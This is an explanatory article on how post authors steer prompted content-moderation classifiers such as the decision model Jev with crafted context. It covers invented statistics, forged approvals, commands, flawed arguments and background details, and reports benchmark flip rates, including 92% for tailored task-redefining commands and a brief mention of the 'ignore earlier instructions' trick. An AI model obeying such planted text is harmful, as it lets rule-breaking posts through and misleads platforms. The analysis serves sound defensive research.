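# How authors can steer prompted content classifiers with misleading context, and what masking numbers and other defences achieve

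## What a prompted classifier reads, and which part of it the author writes

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules, and acting on the posts that break them. There are too many posts for people to check alone, so software screens them first. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how that software developed. It began with keyword filters, which small spelling changes could defeat, then moved to classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and then to large language models that are given the rules in plain words.

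A prompted classifier, which belongs to the last group, is a language model that receives a post and a question or policy in words, and returns a label without having been trained for that task. The policy and the post both reach the model as text, and the post's author wrote part of that text. An author who wants a different label can add a statistic, an argument or a sign of authority and leave the rest of the post unchanged. Crafted context is text that an author adds for this purpose. How well it works, and what the operator (the company running the classifier) can do about it, depend first on exactly what goes into the model.

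### How a moderation request is put together

Take an invented platform with a rule against calls to shut people out of public places because of their nationality. One user writes:

> Veldanians should not be allowed in the town pool. A council survey found that 87% of residents feel safer without them.

(Veldania and the survey are fictional.) The first sentence breaks the rule on its own. The second adds a figure with no link, date or sample size, but the post calls for the same exclusion without it, so the correct label under this rule is "violation" either way. Under a different rule, such as one against made-up statistics, the classifier would have to judge the 87% itself.

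The classifier never receives the post alone. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, write the input q as three pieces of text joined end to end:

q = concat(instruction; policy; content)

The instruction states the task, the policy states the rule, and the content is the material to judge. From q the model produces a probability for each possible label. With two labels, where y = 1 stands for a violation and y = 0 for none, the system predicts a violation when

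P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ

The operator sets the threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1, using posts whose correct labels are known. The aim may be a certain precision (the share of predicted violations that really are violations), a certain recall (the share of real violations that the system finds), or a balance between the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed violations. Liu and colleagues train their models for the task, so those models are not prompted classifiers in the strict sense, but their input has the same structure.

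The probability depends on all of q. If the survey sentence lowers it from 0.82 to 0.55, the formula does not mark the change as an error, because that sentence is part of the content like any other sentence.

A service can also use two thresholds. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on automated decisions, gives the example of a service that sends every case with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer and treats the rest as a no or yes. A moderation platform using these thresholds would leave up a post that scores below 0.3 and remove one that scores above 0.7. Suppose the first sentence about the pool scores 0.82 by itself, so the platform removes it. If the survey sentence lowers the score to 0.55, a moderator has to review the post. If it lowers the score to 0.25, the post stays up without review.

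A review band only helps if doubtful posts get middling scores. Liu and colleagues found that models which write out their reasoning before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion before the model produces the label. Few posts then fall in a band from 0.3 to 0.7. To smooth the scores, the researchers sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and average the resulting scores.

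### Who writes each part

The "content" a prompted classifier reads can include more than the post. The template that Liu and colleagues print also has slots for the account name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A platform may add replies or notes from users who reported the post. This context helps because the same words can be a threat from one account and a quotation from another.

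| Part of the input | Who controls it | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction, policy, permitted labels | Operator | The rule on nationality and public places |
| Text of the post | Author | Both sentences, including the 87% |
| Account name, bio, stated country | Author | A bio that names a profession |
| Earlier posts | Author | Last week's posts about the pool |
| Follower count | Platform counts, other accounts supply | 12,400 |
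| Replies, quoted posts, notes on reports | Third parties | A reply that disputes the survey |

An author can prepare a bio or a run of earlier posts long before writing anything that breaks a rule. The platform counts the author's followers, so the count is accurate, but an author can buy followers.

The operator joins the pieces into one string, separated by headings such as "Bio" that are themselves text. The model has to infer from wording and position which words are the operator's instructions and which are only material to judge.

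### Why platforms put the policy in a prompt

In the older method, the classifier does not read the policy. A policy team writes guidelines, annotators label posts by those guidelines, and training adjusts a model's weights until its output fits the labels. When the policy changes, the old labels no longer match it, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling them is often impractical. Liu and colleagues describe a slow process for producing new labels, in which policy makers label a few hundred examples and reviewers then train for a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction.

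When the policy is in the prompt, the operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, and the new rule applies to the next post. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this policy-as-prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two freely downloadable models that apply a policy the developer supplies at the time of classification. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI uses a related internal tool because updating safety policies in production this way is faster than retraining a classifier.

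This convenience comes with lower accuracy on at least some tasks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models, which reason from a written policy, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power.

The wording of the policy also affects how a prompted classifier labels a post. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classify 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled, using several versions of the same policy. Versions laid out in bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and wordy ones the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but they produced different labels for some of the same texts, which an operator who watched only the average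 would have missed. When a prompted classifier gets a post wrong, the cause may be the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or the interaction of the two, and Palla and colleagues point out that these are hard to tell apart afterwards. Context crafted to mislead the classifier is another possible cause.

### Typed decision models

A program that needs a yes or no from a general language model has to extract it from the text the model writes. A typed decision model returns only a probability, one of the given options or a score. The best-known example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in mid-September 2026. Others soon followed, including Microsoft-Decision-1. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a direct competitor to Jev.

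A request to Jev consists mainly of a "state", which is the material to judge, and questions, each with its own instructions and options. TypeSafe's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three question types. "Choice" picks an option from a list, "Score" places the state on a scale, and "Noul" gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. For moderation, the post goes into the state and the policy into the instructions.

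*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release, describes how this interface differs from related ones. The caller names the options in each request, whereas an ordinary trained classifier has a fixed set. The model can answer several questions about the same state in one pass, each in isolation from the others. Its intended output is the probability itself, which other software can sort by or compare with a threshold. Tang and Zheng found no independent advantage in accuracy for the typed output over reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. The clearest gains were in speed and cost.

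TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate" and never makes type errors. Never making type errors means that when Jev is asked for one of two labels, it returns one of the two, but that label can still be wrong. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that the guarantee held in every condition tested, including those that reversed the decision.

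Putting the policy and the post in separate fields, instead of joining them in one string, keeps the author's words out of the instruction field. The author can still influence the answer, because a useful classifier's answer has to depend on the state, which holds the post, and the survey sentence is in the post.

### How accurate these classifiers are before anyone attacks them

The most relevant test for moderation comes from *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), which ran six configurations of decision models on four English hate-speech datasets, with no training on the task and no attacker. MHS and HateXplain consist of real comments and posts from social networks. Annotators wrote the texts in Dynamic to fool hate-speech classifiers, and HateCheck contains constructed test cases for abilities such as recognising negation. The measure is macro-F1, the average of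 the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and averaging it across the classes means a model cannot score well by getting only the common class right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | .826 | .691 | .738 | .960 |
| Laya (open decision model) | .655 | .695 | .733 | .701 |
| Decider (open decision model) | .586 | .801 | .677 | .730 |
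| GPT-5.6 Luna (general model) | .858 | .691 | .677 | .974 |
| GPT-6 Sol (general model) | .897 | .682 | .776 | .976 |

No model scores highest on every dataset. The general models beat every decision model by a statistically reliable margin only on Dynamic. On HateCheck, Jev comes within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol at about 3% of the cost ($0.033 against $1.177 per thousand texts), which partly explains the interest in it. But Jev and the two general models all score far lower on MHS and HateXplain than on HateCheck. No model in the table scores much above .80 on the two datasets of real posts, the kind of text a moderation platform has to handle.

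Classifiers trained on labelled examples did well on texts from the dataset they were trained on but poorly on other datasets. DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on one dataset at a time, reached .80 to .82 on test texts from the same dataset. After training on MHS, it scored .273 on HateCheck. A platform with plenty of labels under its own current policy may still prefer a trained classifier, but a platform without them has little reason to use one trained on someone else's labels.

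Paschalides and colleagues also tested policy-as-prompt by running the models with only the names of the labels, and again with the dataset's own definition of hate speech and descriptions of the labels. The added text changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of predictions across the six decision-model configurations, depending on model and dataset. It did not improve predictions overall. Of 28 comparisons (the six configurations and one model built to apply written policies, on four datasets each), 8 showed a reliable gain, 8 a reliable loss, and 12 neither. One open model, SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B, changed its prediction on 20.9% of the Dynamic texts, with 7.1% going from wrong to right and 13.8% from right to wrong. Jev changed the fewest predictions, between 2.8% and 10.6%.

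Some of the losses may come from the labels rather than the models, because annotators do not always follow the definition in a dataset's documentation. A model that applied that definition correctly could then be marked wrong. For HateXplain, the original annotation instructions are unpublished, so the researchers had to borrow a definition from an earlier paper. Still, an honest paragraph from the operator changed a tenth to a quarter of the labels in many of these runs, so it would be surprising if a misleading sentence from an author changed none.

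Two fixes gave mixed results. TypeSafe advises splitting a complicated judgment into narrow questions, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combining the answers in code. On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, this helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. Replacing the 0.5 threshold with one chosen using 200 labelled texts raised SemIf's score on Dynamic from .674 to .718 without any extra questions, but barely changed Laya's score on that dataset.

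### What an attacker wants and knows

The simplest aim is to turn a correct "violation" into "no violation", which is what the author of the pool post needs to keep it up. A different attacker wants somebody else's harmless post taken down, and has to work through the fields that third parties control, such as a reply or a note on a report. In Hu and colleagues' terms, both are attacks on integrity, because they make the system act on a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no wrong answer, in which the attacker pushes correct answers into the range that goes to human review, to overload moderators with cases the software would otherwise have settled.

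How much of the request the attacker can write also matters, and Hu and colleagues distinguish two tiers of access. In the first, the attacker writes part of the state, such as a post under moderation. In the second, the attacker also controls text inside the question, such as the descriptions of the options. A platform's users should normally have only the first tier of access, unless the operator builds the options from user text.

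An ordinary user sees only whether a post stays up. The attackers in *JevAdvBench* can query the model's public interface repeatedly, up to a fixed budget, and see the exact probabilities each time, though they have no access to its weights or training data. Most platforms would show an author less than that, but an author who guesses which commercial model a platform uses can test text on it privately. If the model is free to download, as gpt-oss-safeguard is, no provider has a record of the tests. The operator's exact prompt then remains hidden, although platforms publish at least a summary of their rules. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and tailors text to it.

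### Flip rate and false alarm rate

The flip rate is the share of initially correct decisions that an added text turns into wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts and gets 850 right. After a misleading sentence is added to each of those 850, it gets 170 of them wrong. The flip rate is 170/850, or 20%. The 150 posts it first got wrong are not counted. The added sentences must be answer-preserving, meaning they leave the correct label unchanged. Otherwise some of the 170 "errors" would be correct responses to new information.

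Some flips occur even when the input is unchanged, because identical requests can get different answers. Hu and colleagues sent Jev unchanged questions that it had earlier answered correctly, and 4 of 2,388 calls (0.17%) returned wrong answers. They therefore send each altered question three times and count a flip only if at least two answers are wrong. Tang and Zheng cite another study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat, so a 1% flip rate on a small sample is very weak evidence that altering the input had an effect.

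Flip rates for two classifiers are also not quite comparable if one was already much weaker, because each rate covers only the posts that its own classifier got right. A single figure combines violations that now pass with harmless posts that the platform now removes, and a platform would want to know which kind makes up most of the 170 flips.

A second measure for defences is the false alarm rate, the share of untampered inputs that a safeguard flags. A safeguard that flags 40 of 1,000 untampered posts has a rate of 4%, which would mean 40,000 false alarms a day on a platform with a million such posts daily. A low flip rate is not enough to show that a defence works well, because a safeguard that flagged every post would stop every attack but have a false alarm rate of 100%.

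## When a changed label is manipulation and when it is a correct response to evidence

A flip rate counts wrong decisions, so computing one requires first deciding which changed labels are wrong. Suppose the author of the pool post adds a line before it: "A leaflet on my street reads as follows, and I find it shameful." The words about Veldanians are unchanged, but the author is now reporting a call for exclusion and condemning it, so a classifier that switches from "violation" to "no violation" is correct. If the author instead adds only the council survey, the post still calls for exclusion, and the same switch is an error. The author added a sentence in both cases, and the classifier has to tell them apart mostly from the post itself.

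### Two tests for an added text

Hu and colleagues count an added text as answer-preserving if a careful human would still give the original answer. This criterion depends only on the resulting answer, so the text may contain anything, including new information. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of test in *JevOut*, a study of how background details mislead decision models. An added sentence may introduce a relevant fact, provided that it neither makes another answer correct nor leaves the original answer in doubt.

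*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) counts an addition as fact-invariant only if it adds no facts about the case beyond what the original record states or strictly entails. The addition also may not contradict the record, alter the question, dictate an answer or claim official status. It may use general knowledge and reinterpret facts already in the record.

The two tests can come apart in either direction:

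| Addition | Answer-preserving | Fact-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| The 87% survey, added to the call for exclusion | Yes | No, it reports a survey |
| A remark that the call for exclusion is only about crowding | Yes | Yes, it reinterprets existing words |
| The line about the leaflet | No | No |
| An insult, added to a harmless post about Veldanians | No | Yes, it states no fact |

The last row is specific to content moderation. Adding an insult can turn a permitted post into a forbidden one even if the insult makes no factual claim, because the classifier has to judge the added words too.

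Each addition has to be judged separately for whether it leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the results depend heavily on who judges. Hu and colleagues had language models review 7,802 altered requests. The first reviewer applied a lenient standard. Variants that had fooled at least one model then went through a stricter review, which removed a variant only if a model from another provider agreed. The review left 5,586 variants. Jev's flip rate was 55.1% before the review and 46.3% after it, or 32.3% if every removed variant counts as a failed attack. Only 43% of the variants that added irrelevant background passed the review, because the model that wrote them often included facts that bore on the question.

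Hu and colleagues checked the reviews against 52 labels from another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The lenient review agreed with 75% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the strict review. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.) Because the comparison labels also came from a model, they only indirectly stand in for the careful human in the definition. The strict criteria also treat text inserted into the passage under judgment as a change to the question, and this rule decided 221 removals. On a platform, almost anything an author adds to a post becomes part of that passage.

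### Judging a change by its source

Wang and colleagues define a changed decision as legitimate exactly when an authorised change in the facts accounts for it, and as manipulation otherwise. An authorised change comes from a source that the operator allows to supply or correct facts, such as a designated reviewer. The definition does not require judging the new answer, or whether a comment is true or persuasive.

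They combine this definition with an argument that a fact-invariant comment can never justify overturning a correct decision:

1. The correct decision D* depends only on the rule R and the facts of the case F, so D* = R(F).
2. The question fixes R. The original record and authorised changes supply F.
3. The comment comes from an unauthorised source and states no new fact, so R, F and D* are the same after it as before.
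4. The model decided correctly before the comment arrived.
5. Any different decision afterwards is therefore wrong.

The first premise rests on invariance, a principle of rational choice that says two equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. People often violate this principle, and psychologists call such a violation a framing effect. If the premises hold, a researcher can count errors without asking anyone whether the new answer might be right.

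The second premise is doubtful where the rule is vague. A rule against shutting people out of public places may or may not cover a proposal for separate swimming hours. A comment that argues for one reading bears on what R is, even though it adds no fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will see such comments as editing the question. Their attack flipped 20 of 58 decisions when it could reinterpret the criterion and 15 when it could not, so the objection reduces their result without removing it. Some of these cases may still have no single correct answer to preserve.

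The fourth premise sometimes only barely holds. In one example, Jev rated a sarcastic review that calls a film "best enjoyed by frat boys". Two comments that read the phrase as praise raised the score from 0.50 (negative) to 2.01 (neutral) on a scale from 0 to 4. But 0.50 lies on the boundary between two levels of the scale, so the original decision was shaky. Most cases were firmer. In 71 of 75 successful attacks on Jev, both the correct answer and the flip were stable when the queries were repeated.

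Wang and colleagues' definition can also count a correct label change as manipulation. Suppose a classifier misses a coded insult, then labels the post correctly after another user explains the code in a reply. The correction counts as manipulation because that user had no authority to change the label. Wang and colleagues accept this consequence and would route such comments through an authorised reviewer. That is a defensible security policy, since an operator may not want strangers to change decisions even when they are right.

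The division between record and comment is also hard to apply to moderation, because a post's author writes the record. Wang and colleagues study a fixed record followed by labelled comments from outsiders, and they exclude attackers who can write into the record. If the author of a post counts as an authorised source, nothing in the post can be manipulation, not even the invented survey. If the author doesn't, the line about the leaflet cannot legitimately change the label, although it should.

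A workable test for manipulation has to accept that the author decides what the post says, including whether it endorses, quotes or mocks a view. But it cannot give the author's word special weight on how a town's residents answered a survey or what the platform's rule means.

### An audit of earlier successes

Published flip rates depend heavily on which of the two tests is used. The instructions in *JevOut* allowed the model that wrote the additions to invent details about the people, objects and setting of a case. Wang and colleagues ran the published code against Jev on three public benchmarks and had a language model uninvolved in the attack examine the added text in every successful attack.

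| Benchmark | Initially correct | Flipped | Flipped, and text passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 93 | 25 | 10 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 67 | 40 | 2 |
| SST-5 (sentiment of film reviews) | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 221 | 125 | 24 |

Of the 125 successes, 99 had added new facts. The raw flip rate was 56.6%, but it was 10.9% when counting only successes that passed the check.

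Some of these 99 changed decisions may still be wrong. Suppose the evidence in a murder mystery points to the gardener, and an author adds that the cook had quarrelled with the victim. A sensible reader would suspect the cook a little more but still name the gardener. A model that switches to the cook has made a mistake, but the fact-invariance test does not count it because the addition is a new fact. So 10.9% covers the errors that can be established without judging the new answers, while 56.6% is the error rate only if no addition changed the right answer.

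Xu and colleagues' own earlier check gave a very different result. Three annotators, who did not know which additions had worked, reviewed 250 successful ones from attacks on four systems. By majority vote, they judged that 91.6% were natural, preserved the answer and contained no decisive new evidence. Among 100 additions that had not caused a flip, the figure was 93%. Both checks can be right, because they used different questions and different samples.

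Two studies got different results on how consistently people can judge whether an altered text keeps the same correct answer. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79. Wang and colleagues had two graduate students examine 90 successes from three attacks. The students agreed well on whether a text added a new fact (kappa 0.78), but hardly at all on whether it would change the correct decision (kappa 0.08, and 0.14 after clearer instructions). Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so these low values may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, it looks easier to judge consistently whether a text states a new fact.

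The students' labels also give a rough range for the audited success rate. Of 30 *JevOut* successes, 13 had no violation that both students flagged, and 4 had none that either student flagged. Applying those shares to the raw rate of 56.6% gives about 25% and 8%, and the automated figure of 10.9% is towards the lower end. Wang and colleagues also present a competing attack, which flips about a third of Jev's correct decisions, and their test favours that attack. But the human labels support their main complaint, that many of the earlier successes had changed the facts of the case.

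Fact-invariance is too strict a filter for crafted statistics, though. The 87% figure is a new claim, so a flip rate measured only on fact-invariant text would leave out every invented survey. To decide whether a classifier was wrong to respond to a figure, we need some account of how much weight the figure deserved.

### How much an interested author's figure should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives one. Let V stand for "the post is a violation" and N for "it is not". In terms of odds, the rule reads:

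odds of V after the figure = odds of V from the text alone × P(figure | V) / P(figure | N)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often authors of violating posts include such a figure with how often authors of harmless posts do, among posts whose text is otherwise alike.

Suppose the text alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for a violation, a probability of 80%. The classifier treats an added statistic as 5 to 1 evidence against a violation, a likelihood ratio of 1/5. The odds become 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The label flips if the threshold is 0.5, and the post goes to a moderator if probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 trigger a review.

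Whether the drop is justified depends on what authors actually do. Take 1,000 posts with this kind of text, of which 800 are violations and 200 are harmless:

| Who cites such figures | Violating posts with a figure | Harmless posts with a figure | Share of posts with a figure that violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of violators, 50% of honest authors | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 30% of both | 240 | 60 | 80% |
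| 40% of violators, 20% of honest authors | 320 | 40 | 89% |

The classifier behaves as if the first row were true. If violators cite such figures as often as honest authors do, the second row applies and the probability should have stayed at 80%. If violators cite them more often, a statistic is a reason for more suspicion.

There is good reason to expect something close to the second row. Typing a number takes almost no effort, and an author whose post breaks a rule has at least as much reason to do it as anyone else. Even if honest authors cited more numbers at first, violators could copy them once they noticed that numbers helped. An operator could estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled posts, but the estimate would go out of date as authors reacted to it.

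The 87% figure in the pool post is also irrelevant, because the rule forbids calls for exclusion and how safe residents feel doesn't affect whether the post makes one. The figure would deserve almost no weight even if a neutral statistician had added it.

### Cheap talk and messages that can be checked

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). A sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals the truth only roughly. The messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

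Authors and platforms often want different things, because nearly every author wants their post to stay up, whether or not it breaks a rule. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses senders like this, whose preferences do not depend on the truth. In its model, every message that such a sender uses in equilibrium must bring the same payoff, because otherwise the sender would always choose the one with the higher payoff.

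Under that condition, a platform that removes posts whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 50% will remove a post whose probability starts at 80%, whatever message the author sends. The platform's probabilities after the possible messages must average 80%, so at least one message leaves the probability at 80% or higher and leads to removal. Since all messages must serve the author equally well, they all lead to removal. An author therefore cannot persuade a rational platform not to remove a post by making claims that any other author could make just as easily.

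Cheap talk can still be informative, however. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank prefers the second reform to the first, and prefers either to no reform. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if the probability that it is good exceeds 3/4, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4.

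Suppose the think tank always recommends the second reform when it is good, and a third of the time when it is not. The recommendation then leaves the lawmaker exactly 3/4 confident that the reform is good, and the lawmaker adopts it half the time. The think tank values a half chance of its favourite outcome as much as certain adoption of the first reform, so it has no reason to abandon the scheme, and the lawmaker learns something. A platform that can limit a post's reach as well as remove it has more than two options, so the simple argument for ignoring authors may not apply.

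These models also assume that the receiver understands the sender's incentives. A language model may not understand them, and it may have learned to associate precise figures with careful writing. The theory therefore gives a standard for judging the classifier's behaviour but does not predict it.

Messages that the receiver can verify work differently. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains that when the two sides' interests are far apart, messages reveal nothing if senders can lie without penalty, but reveal everything if senders can stay silent but cannot lie. Senders with the best evidence show it, which lowers the receiver's opinion of those who stay silent and gives senders with the next-best evidence a reason to show theirs. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, uses "scepticism" to describe the receiver's assumption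 that a sender who discloses incompletely is hiding something unfavourable.

Between these extremes is Kartik's model, in which lying carries a penalty. Senders then exaggerate, and receivers discount what they hear. A platform that suspends accounts for invented statistics imposes such a penalty, although somebody with a throwaway account has little to lose.

A figure that passes a check can still mislead, because the author chose which figures to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost than the others. Every number on the chart may be right, but the buyer still has to wonder whether the salesman has other charts that he chose not to show.

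The effect of selection can be large. Suppose now that the rule forbids false claims, that a post claims the pool has become less safe, and that the text alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is false. Any single genuine survey has a 50% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A supporting survey picked at random is therefore 5 to 1 evidence for the claim, and the fall to 44% is correct. An author who can look through several independent surveys and cite a favourable one provides much less evidence:

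| Surveys the author can choose from | Chance of a supporting one if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Correct probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 72% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 80% |

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people handle selectively disclosed evidence. In their experiment, senders saw genuine signals about a hidden quantity and could show the receiver one or three of them. The smallest pools held no more signals than the sender could show, and the largest held 50. Most senders showed the most favourable signals. As the pool grew, receivers became more sceptical, but not enough, and their guesses were still too high. A minority of senders held back favourable signals that would have misled, which kept the messages somewhat more informative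 than the theory predicts. Receivers in the experiment were told how large the pool was, whereas a classifier that reads one true statistic in a post has no information about how many others the author passed over.

### Four hard cases

A platform forbids made-up statistics, and the entire text of a post is the claim that a council survey found 87% of residents feel safer without Veldanians. The council ran no such survey. The figure is the violation, so adding it is neither answer-preserving nor fact-invariant, and the probability of a violation ought to rise. Wang and colleagues' definition, read literally, would call that rise manipulation because an unauthorised author caused it. The definition works better if the author has authority only over what the post claims, and someone else has to establish whether the survey exists. A classifier with no access to council records can recognise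 the claim but has little basis for calling it false.

True figures raise a different problem. Suppose official records show that Veldanians make up 4% of the town and receive 9% of its littering fines, and a user quotes this accurately before calling them dirty by nature. The figure would pass any source check, but the post would still break a rule against demeaning people for their nationality. Adding the figure is answer-preserving because the insult determines the correct label with or without it. The right label is less clear if the author leaves out the insult and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The insinuation then depends on the figure, so deleting the figure would remove whatever offence there was. Experienced moderators could disagree about that post, and without an agreed label it makes no sense to count it in a flip rate.

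A rebuttal can contain nearly the same words as the post it answers. Someone might write that people keep sharing a claim that 87% of residents feel safer without Veldanians, and that the council never ran such a survey. This post does not violate the rule against calls for exclusion, and the classifier should reach that label because of what the author added. The label should not depend on whether the denial is true, since a mistaken rebuttal still makes no call for exclusion. A violator can add a number and still spread the same message, but adding a sincere rebuttal would mean giving that message up. A token disclaimer followed by the same call for exclusion should not change the label, because the author is still spreading the message.

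The number an author supplies in a review may be the best evidence of their opinion. Someone who gives a restaurant two stars out of five knows better than anybody what they thought of it, and usually has no reason to mislead a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Another customer's five stars would be no evidence of that reviewer's opinion. Wang and colleagues' test on film reviews also asked only about the original review, so outsiders' comments should not have changed the rating. If the question is whether the review is genuine, the reviewer's own stars lose most of their value as evidence, because a paid reviewer can award five as easily as a satisfied customer can. A typed decision model such as Jev can receive both questions about the same review in one request, and it would have to give the stars a lot of weight when judging whether the review is favourable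 but very little when judging whether it is genuine.

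## Commands, arguments and background details that change labels

Besides the invented survey, an author could add to the pool post a false claim that somebody has already approved the post, an argument that the rule does not apply, or a description of how crowded the pool gets in summer. Researchers have measured the effects of these kinds of addition separately, most often on Jev, and found that they overturn anywhere from under 2% to 92% of correct decisions.

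### The kinds of crafted context

| Kind | What the author might add to the pool post |
|---|---|
| Command | A line that tells the classifier which label to return, or that its task has changed |
| Forged verdict | A line that looks like the result of an earlier check that cleared the post |
| Third-party opinion | A remark that a neighbour read the post and saw nothing wrong with it |
| Flawed argument | Reasoning that ends in the conclusion that the post is really about crowding |
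| Background detail | A sentence about the pool's opening hours or the summer heat |

Commands are instruction injection, and so are messages faked to look as if they come from the operator. A forged verdict resembles evidence and contains no order. An opinion is presented without any claim to official standing, and an argument is an opinion with reasons added. A background detail is hard to recognise as an attack because it expresses no view on the label.

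Swapping in a synonym or dropping a letter keeps the meaning of a post, so a classifier that changes its label has mislabelled content it labelled correctly before. Crafted context usually leaves the original words alone and adds new ones, and the classifier has to determine how much the new ones matter. Commands, arguments and background details can overlap. For example, the 87% figure is a background detail if it only appears in the post, but part of an argument if the author reasons from it.

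### Flip rates on one benchmark

The October 2026 version of *JevAdvBench* makes the widest comparison, covering 862 questions in 71 scenarios. For each question and method of attack, a language model wrote candidate edits, received feedback on how far they had moved Jev's answer, and wrote more until the answer was clearly wrong or the query budget ran out. Of the 5,586 variants that passed a review to confirm that the correct answer had not changed, Hu and colleagues tested 5,125 on Jev, leaving out those based on questions that Jev got wrong even without an attack. Jev answered only 0.17% of repeated, unchanged requests incorrectly, so the edits account for nearly all of the errors.

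| Method | Candidates kept by the review | Flip rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Command that redefines the task | 69.3% | 92.0% |
| False claim of authority | 89.4% | 86.1% |
| Flawed reasoning | 69.3% | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 43.0% | 67.4% |
| Opinion | 67.4% | 57.5% |
| Misspelling and other character edits | 73.4% | 24.1% |
| Answer option that promotes itself | 96.6% | 21.1% |
| Synonyms | 69.5% | 9.1% |
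| Paraphrase | 92.8% | 8.0% |
| Answer options in a different order | 100% | 2.4% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than 70 surviving variants each.)

The first five methods all add new content to the input, and each flips more than half of Jev's correct decisions. Successful searches for such additions took a median of 24 queries. Changing the form of the text was much less effective, even with more queries. Successful searches took a median of 109 queries for synonyms and 578 for character edits. The self-promoting option also adds new content, but it requires control of an option's description.

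Hu and colleagues also ran the variants on open decision models, including two pairs in which one model was a later version of the other. In one pair, the later version had extra reinforcement learning on web-browsing tasks, and its flip rate did not change. In the other, the later version could reason before answering when it was unsure, and its flip rate was 2.6 percentage points higher. Neither pair was trained against attacks, so the comparison shows only that further training for other purposes did not make these models more resistant.

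### Commands

The 92% figure contrasts with other tests of commands on the same model. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, rebuilt 510 cases in which an AI agent reads output from a software tool containing a planted instruction. Asked to choose the agent's next action from three options, Jev chose the attacker's in 9 cases, or 1.8%. Adding a demand to ignore earlier instructions, a familiar trick against chatbots, weakened the attack. The planted instruction alone raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043. With the demand in front of it, the rise was 0.009, and Jev never chose the attacker's action.

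A comparison of eight systems found similar results. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on Jev, five general language models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models) and two safety classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. For each system, they counted how many of its correctly flagged items it let through once the attack text was added. One task was input moderation, which is deciding whether a chatbot should accept a user's request, and it used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. When direct commands or claims of a good purpose were added, Jev let through at most 1% of the requests it had flagged, and each general model let through at most 6%.

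Crude commands rarely work on Jev. A September 2026 version of *JevAdvBench* used fixed one-line commands without search, and these changed 8.1% to 10.1% of decisions. The commands that reached 92% were tailored to each question and refined with feedback, and they redefined what counted as a correct answer instead of only demanding one.

In the same version, commands in a question's instructions changed 15.3% of decisions, against 2.6% for commands in the criteria that describe the possible answers. An operator who pastes users' text into the instructions therefore puts any commands in it where they are more likely to change the decision. The commands also affected yes/no questions unevenly. The most direct one changed 35 answers from yes to no and only 2 from no to yes. When the question is whether a post breaks a rule, the post's author wants a no. But part of the imbalance is not due to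 the classifier following commands, because unrelated sentences in the question also changed answers almost entirely from yes to no.

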